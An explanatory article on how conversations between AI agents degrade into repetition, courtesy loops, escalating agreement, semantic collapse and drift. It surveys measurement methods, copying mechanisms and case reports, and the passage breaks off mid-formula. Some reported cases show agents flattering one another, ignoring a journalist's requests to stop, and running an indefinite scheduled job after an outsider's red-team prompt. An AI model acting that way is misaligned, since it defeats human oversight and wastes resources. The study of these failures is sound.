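# Repetition loops and convergence in long conversations between AI agents

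## What happens when AI agents talk to each other for a long time

A language model is a program that continues a text, and a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that continues a conversation. An AI agent is a language model that has instructions and takes part in a conversation, sometimes with tools and a memory. When software connects two or more agents so that each answers the others, the exchange can run for hundreds of messages without a person taking part. Developers set up these exchanges for debates, planning, research and simulations of social life. The conversations often degrade over many turns. The agents repeat phrases, thank each other, agree more and more warmly, restate old points in new words, or drop the problem they started with.

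### How the conversation runs

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, staged 20-turn debates between pairs of agents using the usual set-up. Each agent first received a system prompt, a block of standing instructions. For a debate on free college tuition, the prompt placed both agents in an online discussion forum and assigned one the case for free tuition as its own belief and the other the case against. A neutral opening message raised the topic. The agents then replied to each other with no further human input.

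Each message is also added to the context, the text a model reads before it writes its next message. By the fifteenth turn, an agent reads its instructions, the opening and fourteen messages written by language models. The software typically puts the other agent's messages in the slot that holds a person's messages in an ordinary chat product, and the format does not mark the difference.

Researchers call a conversation a closed loop when the agents read only their instructions and what the agents have written. Studies differ in how much of the earlier conversation the agents see. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025), each model reads only the other's latest output and has no instructions. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), three agents read their instructions, the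 most recent messages and passages that the software retrieves each round from a database of older exchanges. Conversation lengths can't be compared directly across studies because the units also differ. A turn ordinarily means one message by one agent, but Maiti and colleagues count two messages as a turn, and in each round of Kong and colleagues' experiment, all three agents act and often react to one another as well.

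A conversation between AI agents is called self-play when the agents are instances of the same model and mixed-play when they are different models. Agents in self-play share their trained weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, but each has its own instructions and its own position in the conversation.

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, partly by chance. It gives every possible next token a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens, where T is a setting called the temperature. If the only candidates are two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, the first is drawn 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token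 with the highest score. Two runs can still differ because, as Kong and colleagues point out, their agents get different names and identifiers in each run, and a small difference at the start can lead to a different conversation.

The scores come from two stages of training. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a model that predicts text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by training it further on sample answers and on judgments about which answers are better. Researchers generally attribute sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter whoever it is talking to, to this second stage. Assistants have habits that suit a conversation with a person, such as thanking, agreeing and offering more help, and they keep them when talking to another assistant with the same habits.

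### The conversation as a repeated map

Apart from the random draws, nothing enters a closed loop from outside, so the context at one turn fixes the odds for everything that comes after. A compact way to write this is

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + sampling noise

where x(t) is the context at turn t and f stands for the model, its instructions and the software around it. The plus sign is loose, since nobody can add a random number to a paragraph. It stands for the token draws.

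This behaviour is easier to see with numbers than with texts. Repeatedly applying f(x) = 0.9x + 0.2 to a starting value of 10 gives 9.2, then 8.48, and 2.97 after twenty steps, as the values fall towards 2. Starting from 0, they climb towards 2 instead. The number 2 is a fixed point because f(2) = 2, and it is also an attractor because other starting values approach it. The starting values that lead to an attractor form its basin. With a little noise at each step, the value hovers around 2 without settling. A cycle repeats several values in order. For example, f(x) = 4 − x sends 1 to 3 and 3 back to 1. This cycle is not an attractor, because other starting values don't approach it. A start at 1.5, for instance, alternates with 2.5 forever.

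The first rule also shows how a long conversation can go wrong even when short ones look fine. One step away from 10 changes the value by 8%, which is easy to overlook. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2025) applies this idea to text. In its experiments, each model received a text and passed on its own version, while the researchers tracked toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length along the chain. They found attractors that depended on the model and the starting text, and the pull toward them was stronger with open-ended instructions than with constrained tasks.

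Repeated paraphrasing can also produce a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on fifteen times. They compared versions by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The average similarity between a version and the one two steps earlier was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.83 for GPT-4o mini. A sentence that had stopped changing would also score high. The evidence for a cycle is that the odd-numbered versions resembled one another more than neighbouring versions did, and so did the even-numbered ones.

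Repeated paraphrasing favours loops because each step depends only on the latest text, and a rewording is easy to reverse. In a conversation with a growing context, individual messages can repeat, but the full context never does because each turn makes the transcript longer.

This is one reason to treat "attractor" as an analogy when discussing conversation. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) proved related results in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. They showed that a language model with a finite context window is equivalent to a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. They also derived results about its stationary distribution (the share of time the process spends in each state in the long run) and about how temperature affects the speed at which the process approaches it. But a stationary distribution may spread over any number of different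 conversations, and the process can take a very long time to approach it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, the number of possible states has about 4,700 digits. A transcript of fifty messages is therefore little evidence of where such a process would end up.

Researchers can only observe finite runs. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) treats the model as a black box, observes it only through numerical representations of its texts, and explicitly does not claim convergence in the limit. He defines an "attractor" as the centre of a stretch in which successive texts stay similar, so any stretch with little enough change has one, whether or not other starting points lead there. He also found that the same model settled when told to paraphrase but kept moving when told to negate, so feeding a model's outputs back into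 it does not by itself produce convergence.

Ko and Geiping describe "attractor-like basins", regions of meaning where each model's self-play debates tend to end. There is decent evidence for these basins, since repeated runs of selected models ended in similar regions, and the pattern persisted when the agents had no sides to argue. One of their supporting figures is weaker evidence than it seems. They divide the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's own, and report that the ratio exceeds 1 for every model. The ratio could not have fallen below 1, because the squared distance between two sets of points already includes the spread of each. The regions are also wide, as the final messages of five of the eight models differed more from topic to topic than their first messages had.

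The term "conversational attractor" can still be used in a modest sense, to mean a pattern that conversations reach from different starting points and that then persists. Experiments can test both the convergence and the persistence.

### Five ways to degrade

In a repetition loop, agents repeat the same or nearly the same wording. For example, when two agents are setting a small library's opening hours, one might write "Saturday mornings should stay open for families" and the other might reply with the same sentence. Most of the conversations that Maiti and colleagues studied ended this way.

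In a courtesy loop, the agents have only pleasantries left to exchange, though their wording can vary. One agent writes "Thank you, it was a pleasure to plan this with you", the second replies "The pleasure was mine, and thank you for your help", and the first agent then thanks the second for that.

Agreement escalates when each message endorses an idea more strongly than the last without giving a new reason. For example, "Closing on Mondays is a good idea" becomes "Closing on Mondays is a brilliant idea, and every library should copy it". The plan may still be sensible, but the agents have no new evidence to justify the added confidence.

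Semantic collapse, the pattern Kong and colleagues studied, is harder to notice. The messages narrow in meaning even while their vocabulary keeps growing. For example, one agent writes, "Most visitors come after work, so evenings matter more than mornings", and the other writes, "Since people drop in once their jobs are done, late hours beat early ones". A reader skimming the transcript could mistake the second message for progress.

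In task drift, a conversation gradually moves away from its problem. For example, agents discussing a reading room's opening hours may go from "The reading room could host a poetry evening" to "Poetry evenings began in the cafés of old cities". Each message follows naturally enough from the one before, but the agents are no longer discussing the opening hours. Real transcripts mix these failures, and a conversation may drift first and start looping later.

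None of the five is model collapse, despite the similar name. Model collapse happens during training. When developers train each generation of models on text from the previous one, the rarer parts of the original human data gradually fade. This damage is in the weights, whereas a conversation changes only the context, so the model is unaffected once it starts with a fresh context. The two may still be connected. Kong and colleagues suggest that text from closed loops has already lost variety before anyone trains on it, so training would amplify that loss. They present this as an implication of their results and did not run the training experiment.

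### Measuring sameness

The simplest measure is Jaccard overlap: the number of distinct words two messages share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together. "Thank you, that is a great plan" and "Thank you, this is a great idea" share thank, you, is, a and great. Together they contain nine distinct words, so the overlap is 5/9, or 0.56. Identical sets of words score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. The library messages come out like this:

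| Pair of messages | Shared words | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition loop | 7 of 7 | 1.00 |
| Escalating agreement | 6 of 14 | 0.43 |
| Courtesy loop | 4 of 16 | 0.25 |
| Task drift | 2 of 15 | 0.13 |
| Semantic collapse | 0 of 25 | 0.00 |

The two messages with the same meaning score lowest of all. Jaccard overlap also ignores word order and how often a word occurs.

BLEU, originally a score for machine translation, accounts for word order by comparing runs of words. For each run length, usually one to four words, it calculates the fraction of runs in one text that also occur in the other. It then takes the geometric mean of those fractions and lowers the score if the first text is too short. In the thank-you pair, the fractions are 5/7, 3/6, 1/5 and 0/4. The zero makes the geometric mean zero, so the plain BLEU score is 0 even though the sentences are nearly identical. Counting runs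 of only up to three words gives 0.41. Many implementations use smoothing to avoid zeros, so BLEU scores for short messages depend heavily on settings. Self-BLEU applies the score to a collection of texts by comparing them all with one another. Like Jaccard overlap, both versions fail to detect paraphrase.

Embedding distance is meant to catch it. A separate model turns each text into a long list of numbers, an embedding, placed so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The distance between embeddings s₁ and s₂ is one minus their cosine similarity:

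1 − (s₁ · s₂) / (‖s₁‖ ‖s₂‖)

Two texts have a distance of 0 when their embeddings point in the same direction. Larger distances are harder to interpret because, as Tacheny explains, embeddings tend to crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts look fairly similar. A distance of 0.2 does not mean that a fifth of the meaning has changed, and distances from different embedding models are not interchangeable. The measure can also miss small differences between texts, including some that determine whether a plan works.

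Kong and colleagues checked whether their version of the distance measure follows meaning. They drew 200 pairs of ten-round stretches and had two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rate how similar the meanings were without access to the distances. Larger distances went with lower ratings, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72. This is reassuring, although a human panel would have been a stronger test.

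A study's results also depend heavily on which texts it compares. The distance between neighbouring messages shows whether the conversation is still changing, and the distance from the opening shows how far it has drifted. A conversation can drift far from its opening and then stop changing, and a study that measured only distance from the opening would miss this. Comparing separate runs at the same turn shows whether different conversations converge.

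The Vendi Score describes a whole set of messages at once. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a table K of the similarities between every pair among n items and divide it by n. They then take its eigenvalues λ, which sum to 1 and show how the variation divides among independent directions. The score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

and reads as an effective number of different items, from 1 when all are identical to n when all are entirely dissimilar. Two messages with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 1.38, so they count as rather less than one and a half messages. Some studies divide by n to get a share. The score takes no account of order: a conversation that alternates between two points gets the same value as one that finishes with the first and moves on to the second. It also inherits the faults of whatever similarity function goes in. And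 it says nothing about quality, so varied nonsense scores well, which is why Friedman and Dieng recommend a quality measure beside it.

Compression ratio measures repetition without a model. A program such as gzip shortens a text by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones, and the ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size. A higher ratio means more repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that the ratio captures much the same information as slower counts of repeated phrases. However, longer texts tend to have higher ratios even when they are no worse written. News articles averaging 452 words had a ratio of 2.62, while human-written summaries averaging 52 words had a ratio of 2.28. A transcript will compress better after fifty turns than after five even if nothing has gone wrong, so a fair comparison uses samples of equal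 length. This measure, too, misses repetition that has been paraphrased.

On all of these measures, agents that agree because they have finished can look like agents that have collapsed. Suppose one library agent writes "Forty staff hours cover five days of eight hours", and the other replies "Yes, five days of eight hours, which uses all forty staff hours". The sum is right and the reply confirms it, but the two messages share 7 of 12 distinct words. Their overlap of 0.58 is higher than for any of the failures in the table except the repetition loop. Embedding distance would also be small, and a few more confirmations would lower the Vendi Score and raise the compression ratio. Telling this apart from collapse requires checking things the scores don't measure, namely whether the answer is correct, whether a reason came before the agreement, and whether there was still work to do. Experiments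 that run for a fixed number of turns make this harder, because agents that settle the matter by the sixth of twenty messages still have to write the other fourteen.

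## How a repeated phrase locks in

Repetition loops are older than chat assistants, and researchers first studied them in models writing alone. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model from that year, continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. Some of their methods searched for the most probable continuation, and these tended to produce repetitive text. One continuation of a story about unicorns in the Andes named a Mexican university and then kept repeating the name.

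The most probable text is poor because human writers mix predictable words with surprising ones, and a search for high probability removes the surprises. Repetition makes the remaining words even more predictable. When Holtzman and colleagues repeated a phrase in the model's context, the phrase's probability rose with each repetition. This happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, regardless of length, including phrases sampled at random.

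### Each copy raises the chance of the next

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability of its tokens. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They used a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. Their 3,000 test sentences included a thousand from Wikipedia, a thousand from books and a thousand made of randomly drawn tokens. They repeated each sentence a hundred times and recorded the probability of every token.

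When a sentence had already appeared once, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable the second time. The average probability rose with further copies, then levelled off. Strings of random tokens showed the same pattern, so a sentence doesn't have to make sense to lock in. Ordinary sentences started with higher probabilities and climbed faster. This makes loops more likely when a model reads its own output, because it mostly writes sentences to which it already gives a high probability. The tendency doesn't come directly from human prose, since only about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia articles repeat the one just before.

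When a model is already likely to repeat each token in a sentence, a small increase in that probability can make it much more likely to repeat the whole sentence. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. At 0.99 per token, the sentence's probability is 0.90, and at 0.998 it is 0.98.

An invented example shows how this plays out over time. Suppose that after writing a certain sentence, an agent has a 20% chance of writing it again. With more copies in the context the chance rises to 60%, then 85%, then 95%, and from there on it stays at 98%. The chance of getting through the first four repeats is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.95, or just under 10%, so the repetition usually dies out by itself. But if the chance of another repeat has risen to p = 0.98, the expected number of further repeats is

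p / (1 − p) = 0.98 / 0.02 = 49

At 0.99 it would be 99. A long conversation also contains many sentences that could start a loop. If twenty different sentences each have that 10% chance of reaching the plateau, independent of one another, the probability that at least one does is 87%. A conversation can therefore go on for a long time with only a few harmless repeats before it starts to loop.

### The circuit that copies

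Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. It consists of many attention heads. At each position, a head gives the earlier tokens different weights and passes on a mixture of information from them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that work together to continue a pattern. The one that does the copying is called an induction head.

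Suppose each word is one token, the context contains "Saturday mornings should stay open for families", and an agent has just written "Saturday" again. When the model processed the first copy, a head in an early layer added to each word's position information about the word before it, so the position of "mornings" also records "Saturday". The induction head, in a later layer, attends to positions that record the current word as the preceding one. Here it attends to "mornings" and raises the score of "mornings" as the next word. Once the agent has written "mornings", the same process raises the score of "should", and so on to the end of the sentence.

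If token B followed token A earlier, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again, whatever the two tokens are. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time, and it must raise that token's score. The 2025 paper *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* measures the attention part on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 1,000 random sequences. By definition, an induction head makes a repeated sequence more likely to continue, but the rest of the model may outweigh its influence.

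The evidence for induction heads is strongest in small models. They form in models with two layers but not in models with one, and removing them from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. For large models, Olsson and colleagues offer mostly correlations, and they present their broader claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning as a hypothesis. Explaining repetition loops requires only the narrower claim that some heads copy. But their experiments were on in-context learning in general, so the claim that the same heads drive repetition loops is an inference, though a natural one.

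A phrase is more likely to be repeated after five copies than after one because the search finds five matching places, all followed by the same next word. The copies also draw attention away from the rest of the context. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave most of its attention to the first few tokens and the latest 128. Once copies filled that recent stretch, the repeated text drew more and more attention. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, also found that some attention heads stayed fixed on a narrow stretch at the end of a looping text.

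Copying is usually useful because names and technical terms have to recur. How strongly a model copies depends on its training text. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that repetition in the training data correlates strongly with repetition in the output. When they blocked some of the attention to repeated words during training, loops became much rarer.

A model can learn from rare training examples to grow more confident in a repetition as it continues. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trained a small model on walks through an invented maze, where a starting point leads to a hub and one of five paths from the hub ends at the goal. At the hub, the training walks went back to the start 30% of the time. In one version, one training example in a thousand was a walk that only shuttled between the start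 and the hub. When a model trained with these examples began to shuttle, the probability that it would go back again rose towards 1. Without them, the probability stayed roughly constant, so the ability to read its own earlier output doesn't automatically make a model more confident in repeating it.

### Two base models and fifty messages

Maiti and colleagues observed loops between two different models, Mistral Nemo Base 2407, with 12 billion parameters, and Llama 2 13B. Both are base models, with no post-training. Each of the 50 conversations started from one seed sentence, and the seeds came in equal numbers from GPT-4o, Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers and novels. Mistral continued the seed, Llama continued Mistral's text, and they alternated until each had written 25 messages. The temperature was 0.7. No message could exceed 50 new tokens, so some broke off mid-sentence and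 the other model continued them.

The researchers counted loops in 35 of the 50 conversations. Some loops began early and others only in the last few exchanges, but once begun, they usually lasted to the end. One conversation, seeded with the subject of railway stations at night, moved to coffee shops and then to "I like to go to the local grocery store", a sentence it repeated with a pharmacy, a post office, a library and a bank. Of the 15 conversations that didn't loop, some moved far from their subject or switched suddenly to computer code, lists or numbers.

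Maiti and colleagues also wrote a rule to find the loops automatically. It marks a conversation as converged when the distance between consecutive messages stays below a cutoff for three steps in a row. They tried embedding distance, Jaccard distance, a distance based on BLEU and a measure of coherence, and embedding distance gave the clearest signal. They chose the cutoffs to match conversations they had already labelled by hand, so the rule makes their judgment repeatable but doesn't check it independently.

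The loops formed even though the software used nucleus sampling, a method designed to prevent them. Holtzman and colleagues had proposed this method, which keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to reach a set total probability and draws from those. In their examples, it largely avoided both repetition and gibberish. Maiti and colleagues set the total to 0.95, so any token with a probability of 0.95 or more is the only one kept. In the invented example, a 98% chance of repeating the whole sentence means that every token in it has a probability of at least 98%. With nucleus sampling, the sentence would therefore repeat endlessly instead of an expected 49 times.

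A temperature of 0.7 makes this happen sooner. If two tokens compete and the software applies the temperature first, a probability of 0.89 rises to 0.95, and the other token can no longer be sampled. Maiti and colleagues didn't report token probabilities, so this is only a possible explanation for why their loops lasted.

Their result shows that a loop doesn't require politeness or a long shared history. The models had no training in courtesy, and each read only the other's last message. The pattern can pass from one model to the other through a single message, because a ten-token sentence fits into 50 tokens five times, and according to the repeated-sentence experiments, one copy already raises the odds of another.

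The 70% figure comes from one pair of models and one conversation per seed, so it may not generalize. With only 50 conversations, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. The study also didn't test Mistral or Llama continuing its own text alone, so it shows that a second model doesn't prevent loops, but not whether the exchange between the two made them more likely.

### Alternating lines and shared grammar

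A loop can alternate between two messages. Wang and colleagues found similar two-step cycles in repeated paraphrasing. In a conversation between two agents, one might keep writing "Shall we open at nine, then?" while the other keeps answering "Nine suits everybody, agreed." Each agent repeats itself exactly, yet neighbouring messages share only one word. The three-in-a-row rule could miss this loop because it compares each message with the one just before. Comparing each message with the one two back would catch the loop at once.

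Keeping the whole conversation in context may favour this pattern. If the partner repeats a line, the context already contains that line followed by the agent's previous answer. An induction head would then raise the score of that answer, and each repeated line would make the other more likely to recur. This follows from how induction heads work, but the paraphrasing experiments don't test it because the model was given only the latest version.

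Agents can also converge in grammar while their words remain different. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, built a collection of conversations between language models and found that the two agents' sentence structures became more similar as a conversation went on. People do this too, and it isn't a failure in itself. The sentences about the grocery store and the pharmacy are an extreme case, where the structure stays fixed and only one slot still changes.

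Olsson and colleagues propose that some attention heads do a looser kind of copying, in which the model continues the current passage the way a similar earlier passage continued. Such heads could carry a sentence pattern from one agent to the other, but this link to conversations is a guess. Agents could also come to sound alike because they are discussing the same subject in the same register.

### Loops in newer models

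Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved. It returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Pipis and colleagues gave several open models problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same run of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its answers, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30%, while the larger model that produced its training data looped in 4%. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops.

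Copying explains why these loops continue better than it explains why they start. Pipis and colleagues trace the start to steps that are hard to learn. In their maze task, the model could not work out which of the five paths was right, so it spread the 70% probability of moving forward across all of them, about 14% each. Going back to the start kept its 30%, which made it the most probable single step. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable step, so it goes back, even though moving forward is more probable in total.

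Something similar could happen to two agents with nothing obvious left to add. In another invented example, an agent has a 30% chance of restating the last point, and twenty possible new points share the other 70% equally. At temperature 1, the agent makes a new point most of the time. At 0.7, the chance of a restatement rises to 52%, and at 0 the agent always restates. Lowering the temperature favors the restatement because each new point has only a 3.5% chance on its own.

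Another maze experiment shows that a model can return to the same choices without copying them. All five paths were equally good guesses, so the model had no reason to prefer any of them. At temperature 0, it kept returning to the same one or two and reached the goal in only 44% of the mazes, compared with about 99% at higher temperatures. Its second choice also stayed the same from one visit to the next 60% of the time, even though the software never took that path on that visit, so copying a recent move can't fully explain the repetition.

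Duan and colleagues compared different kinds of models on 700 tasks that they had designed to cause loops, such as calculating square roots to hundreds of digits and solving logical paradoxes. They separated repeated statements from repeated digits:

| Kind of model | Repeated statements | Repeated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Base (3 models) | 0.2–2.1% | 13.5–20.6% |
| Instruction-tuned (5 models) | 0–2.9% | 17.9–25.0% |
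| Open reasoning models (12 models) | 4.3–44.9% | 9.1–29.9% |
| Models tested through an online service (12 configurations) | 0–4.9% | 4.4–19.4% |

The column of repeated statements is more relevant to conversations, because long calculations often contain repeating digits anyway. Instruction-tuned models, the closest to ordinary chat assistants, rarely repeated statements even on tasks chosen to provoke repetition. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in at most 0.3% of cases. Pipis and colleagues also found that several instruction-tuned models hardly looped, though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was an exception. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier.

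The base models in the table rarely repeated statements either. The two studies used different models and sampling settings, so the percentages can't be compared directly, but a lack of post-training can't be the whole reason for the 35 loops out of 50 between Mistral and Llama. Those models had no task or instructions, could read very little text, and had to keep writing until the 50 messages were complete. Each of these conditions plausibly makes a loop more likely.

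The evidence that larger models loop less is mixed. Larger models looped less within the families that Pipis and colleagues tested on contest problems, and larger models took longer to collapse in the *LoopGuard* experiments. But Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between size and looping. In their tests, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters looped on 29% of tasks, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped on 31%. A larger model may loop less simply because fewer steps are hard for it, and a test that is hard for every model would hide that advantage.

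### What carries over to assistants

An assistant in a long conversation usually reads more than the last message, which can either discourage or encourage repetition. Its instructions and the original question remain in the context, so it has something other than the latest phrase to continue. But the earlier copies of the phrase remain too. If twenty messages end with the same sentence, the model reads twenty copies, whereas a model that reads only 50 tokens can never see more than a few. None of the looping experiments described here varies the length of the shared history, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

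The mechanism carries over to assistants because they still copy from their context and still need to. They also still tend to repeat themselves when the next useful step is hard to find. The 70% rate and the expectation that a loop will consist of identical sentences don't carry over, because post-training seems to make word-for-word repetition of statements uncommon in ordinary assistants, at least when they work alone.

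Repetition can also begin before the wording repeats. Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences in a reasoning model's output by the model's internal state while it wrote them. In a looping example from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the output began cycling through the same groups while the sentences still used different words, and the text repeated exactly only later. An assistant that avoids exact repetition could remain in that earlier stage, which would look like semantic collapse.

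## Why agents keep thanking each other and saying goodbye

Two agents can run out of useful things to write when they finish their task. For example, after one confirms a library's opening hours and the other thanks it, the program that connects them prompts for another message, and the most likely reply is another thank-you.

The simplest program for running a conversation between two agents keeps passing each one's messages to the other and prompting for a reply, without checking whether the conversation is over. People can end a phone call by hanging up, but these agents can only add text, and the other agent has to answer whatever they add.

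Agents also keep thanking each other because models learn from human writing, in which people usually answer thanks with thanks or "you're welcome". Human transcripts end when the people stop, so they contain few examples of silence as a reply. While the agents still have a problem to solve, they follow a polite opening with some work. Once they have solved it, they have little left to say besides courtesies. Each exchange leaves more thanks in the context to copy, so a courtesy loop can become a repetition loop.

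Saying goodbye doesn't end the conversation, because it only adds text to the transcript and the program keeps asking for replies. To let the agents end it, the developer can add a stop signal, which is either a code word or a tool. The program checks for the signal and stops asking for replies when an agent sends the word or calls the tool. Even "goodbye" could be the code word, but the conversation would then also end if an agent used the word in something else, such as a draft of a farewell letter.

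### Early reports

In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) paired agents running on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. One agent played a user who gave instructions, such as a stock trader, and the other an assistant who carried them out, such as a Python programmer. Some pairs ended up thanking each other or saying goodbye endlessly. In some cases the agents recognised that they were in a loop and still carried on. Li and colleagues list this as one of four main problems in the conversations, but they don't report how often it happened.

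The instructions require the assistant to end every solution by asking for the next request, which keeps the work moving but could also prolong a finished conversation. They therefore require the user agent to reply with a single code word once the task is done, and the program then ends the chat.

*MARG* (2024) describes the same problem in a system for reviewing scientific papers, where a leader agent sends messages to a group of workers. The leader would thank the workers, they would answer "You're welcome, Agent 0", and the leader would thank them for their responses. These loops often began when the task was complete and typically ended with exact copies of the same messages. The program detects duplicates and inserts a message telling the agent not to repeat itself.

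The help pages for AutoGen, a toolkit for building conversations between agents, covered this problem. AG2's *Install the correct package*, a copy of those pages from a successor project, calls the repeated thanking a "gratitude loop". The page attributes it to gpt-3.5-turbo failing to retain its instructions and reports that GPT-4 didn't have this problem. It advises developers to forbid expressions of appreciation in the prompt. If "Thank you" or "You're welcome" comes up anyway, the agent should write TERMINATE in its last message.

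According to AG2, the notice works about 90% of the time, though the page describes no test behind the figure. At that rate, about one in ten conversations that would otherwise loop still don't stop. The notice can also end a conversation too early, since an agent may thank its partner for a file halfway through the job.

### Two Claudes that couldn't leave

Better memory for instructions hasn't removed the problem. In *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, Henry Zhang describes connecting two instances of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, over a weekend. A program passed each instance's replies to the other as though a person had written them, until Zhang stopped it by hand. The conversations opened with "Hello there", and the instances usually began by arguing over which of them was Claude. With Sonnet 4.5, both soon agreed that the conversation should end, then spent dozens of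 exchanges announcing that they were about to stop.

The agents' farewells shrank from paragraphs to "Goodbye.", then to thumbs-up emojis and finally to the text "[No response]". Two instances of an older model, Sonnet 4.0, repeated nearly the same pair of sentences dozens of times. Opus 4.6 usually took longer to reach that point. One pair of instances argued for more than twenty exchanges about whether a hot dog is a sandwich before their messages eventually dwindled to invisible characters, which the program delivered as normal messages.

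Zhang's program is partly responsible for the repeated thanks and goodbyes, though Zhang attributes them to the model's design, since a model that receives a message has to produce something. A language model ends each message by writing a special marker, and in principle it could write the marker immediately and leave the message empty. But Zhang's program doesn't check for empty messages, so it would pass the empty message on and ask for the next reply.

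In some runs the agents did have tools for ending the conversation, but the description of one tool forbade its use, and the others came with warnings that using them would kill puppies, cost $10,000 or send an intern running across the office. Sonnet 4.0 called the forbidden tool once, and no model chose to call the others. These runs reveal little about how agents would use an ordinary exit. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude instances that were free to leave usually did so after about seven turns. Zhang's account is informal and gives no rates, so it shows that newer models can get stuck in farewells but not how often they do.

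### When every message triggers a reply

Loops are harder to stop in a group. For his podcast *Shell Game*, the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a startup with five AI agents. *Outdoor Debugging* (Shell Game, 2025) describes a conversation they had on Slack, a workplace chat service. Several agents described weekend hikes they couldn't have taken, and Ratliff joked that it sounded like they were about to have a company offsite. When he came back two hours later, they had exchanged more than 150 messages planning one.

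Ratliff asked the agents to stop, but any incoming message triggered them, so his requests set off more replies. In some of these replies, the agents repeated that he had asked everyone to stop. The agents stopped only after using up the $30 of credit on the account. Ratliff told Practical AI in an interview that there had been hundreds of messages, and concluded that agents will keep going unless they have a very clear way to stop.

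In the set-up he describes, an agent that receives a message first decides whether it needs to do anything, and stops if it doesn't. But the agents replied even to spam, so the option to stay silent had little effect on their strong habit of answering.

A simple calculation shows why the habit matters more in a group. Suppose each agent answers any given message with probability p. In a group of m agents, a message draws

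p(m − 1)

replies on average. If this number is above 1, the exchange tends to grow, and if it is below 1, the exchange dies out. Two agents that answer 90% of the time stop after nine further messages on average. Five agents with the same habit produce 3.6 replies to every message, and for their conversation to die out, each would have to ignore more than three-quarters of what it read. Real agents may answer several messages at once, which slows the growth. Still, the calculation fits Ratliff's experience that he couldn't hold a meeting with more than two agents without setting off a flood of replies.

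### Nine days on Discord

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of AI agents. The agents had email accounts, access to files and the chat service Discord, and permission to run commands on their own machines. Two of them seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. A person had actually been stepping in every few messages to keep them writing.

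The researchers then tried to create a real loop. Someone who didn't own the agents told two of them, Ash and Flux, to reply whenever the other posted, giving their thoughts and asking a follow-up question. The exchange ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other instead of falling into pleasantries, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

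This is good evidence that an outsider can start a conversation that nothing in the software will end. It is weaker evidence that agents loop by themselves, because the instruction required a question in every message, so there was always something to answer. In an earlier attempt, Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second Flux, but after about six minutes it recognized the mistake and ended the conversation without help. Shapira and colleagues note that Cemri and colleagues (2025), who compiled the MAST catalogue of multi-agent failures, also found circular exchanges across seven frameworks.

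Sixty thousand tokens is very little for nine days. It amounts to 300 messages of 200 tokens each if the figure covers only new text, or 25 such messages if it includes what the agents reread before each reply.

### What rereading costs

The gap between those two numbers comes from the way agents read. If the program sends the whole conversation to the model for every reply, the second message requires reading one earlier message, the third requires reading two, and so on. For n messages of L tokens each, the total is

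L × n(n − 1) / 2

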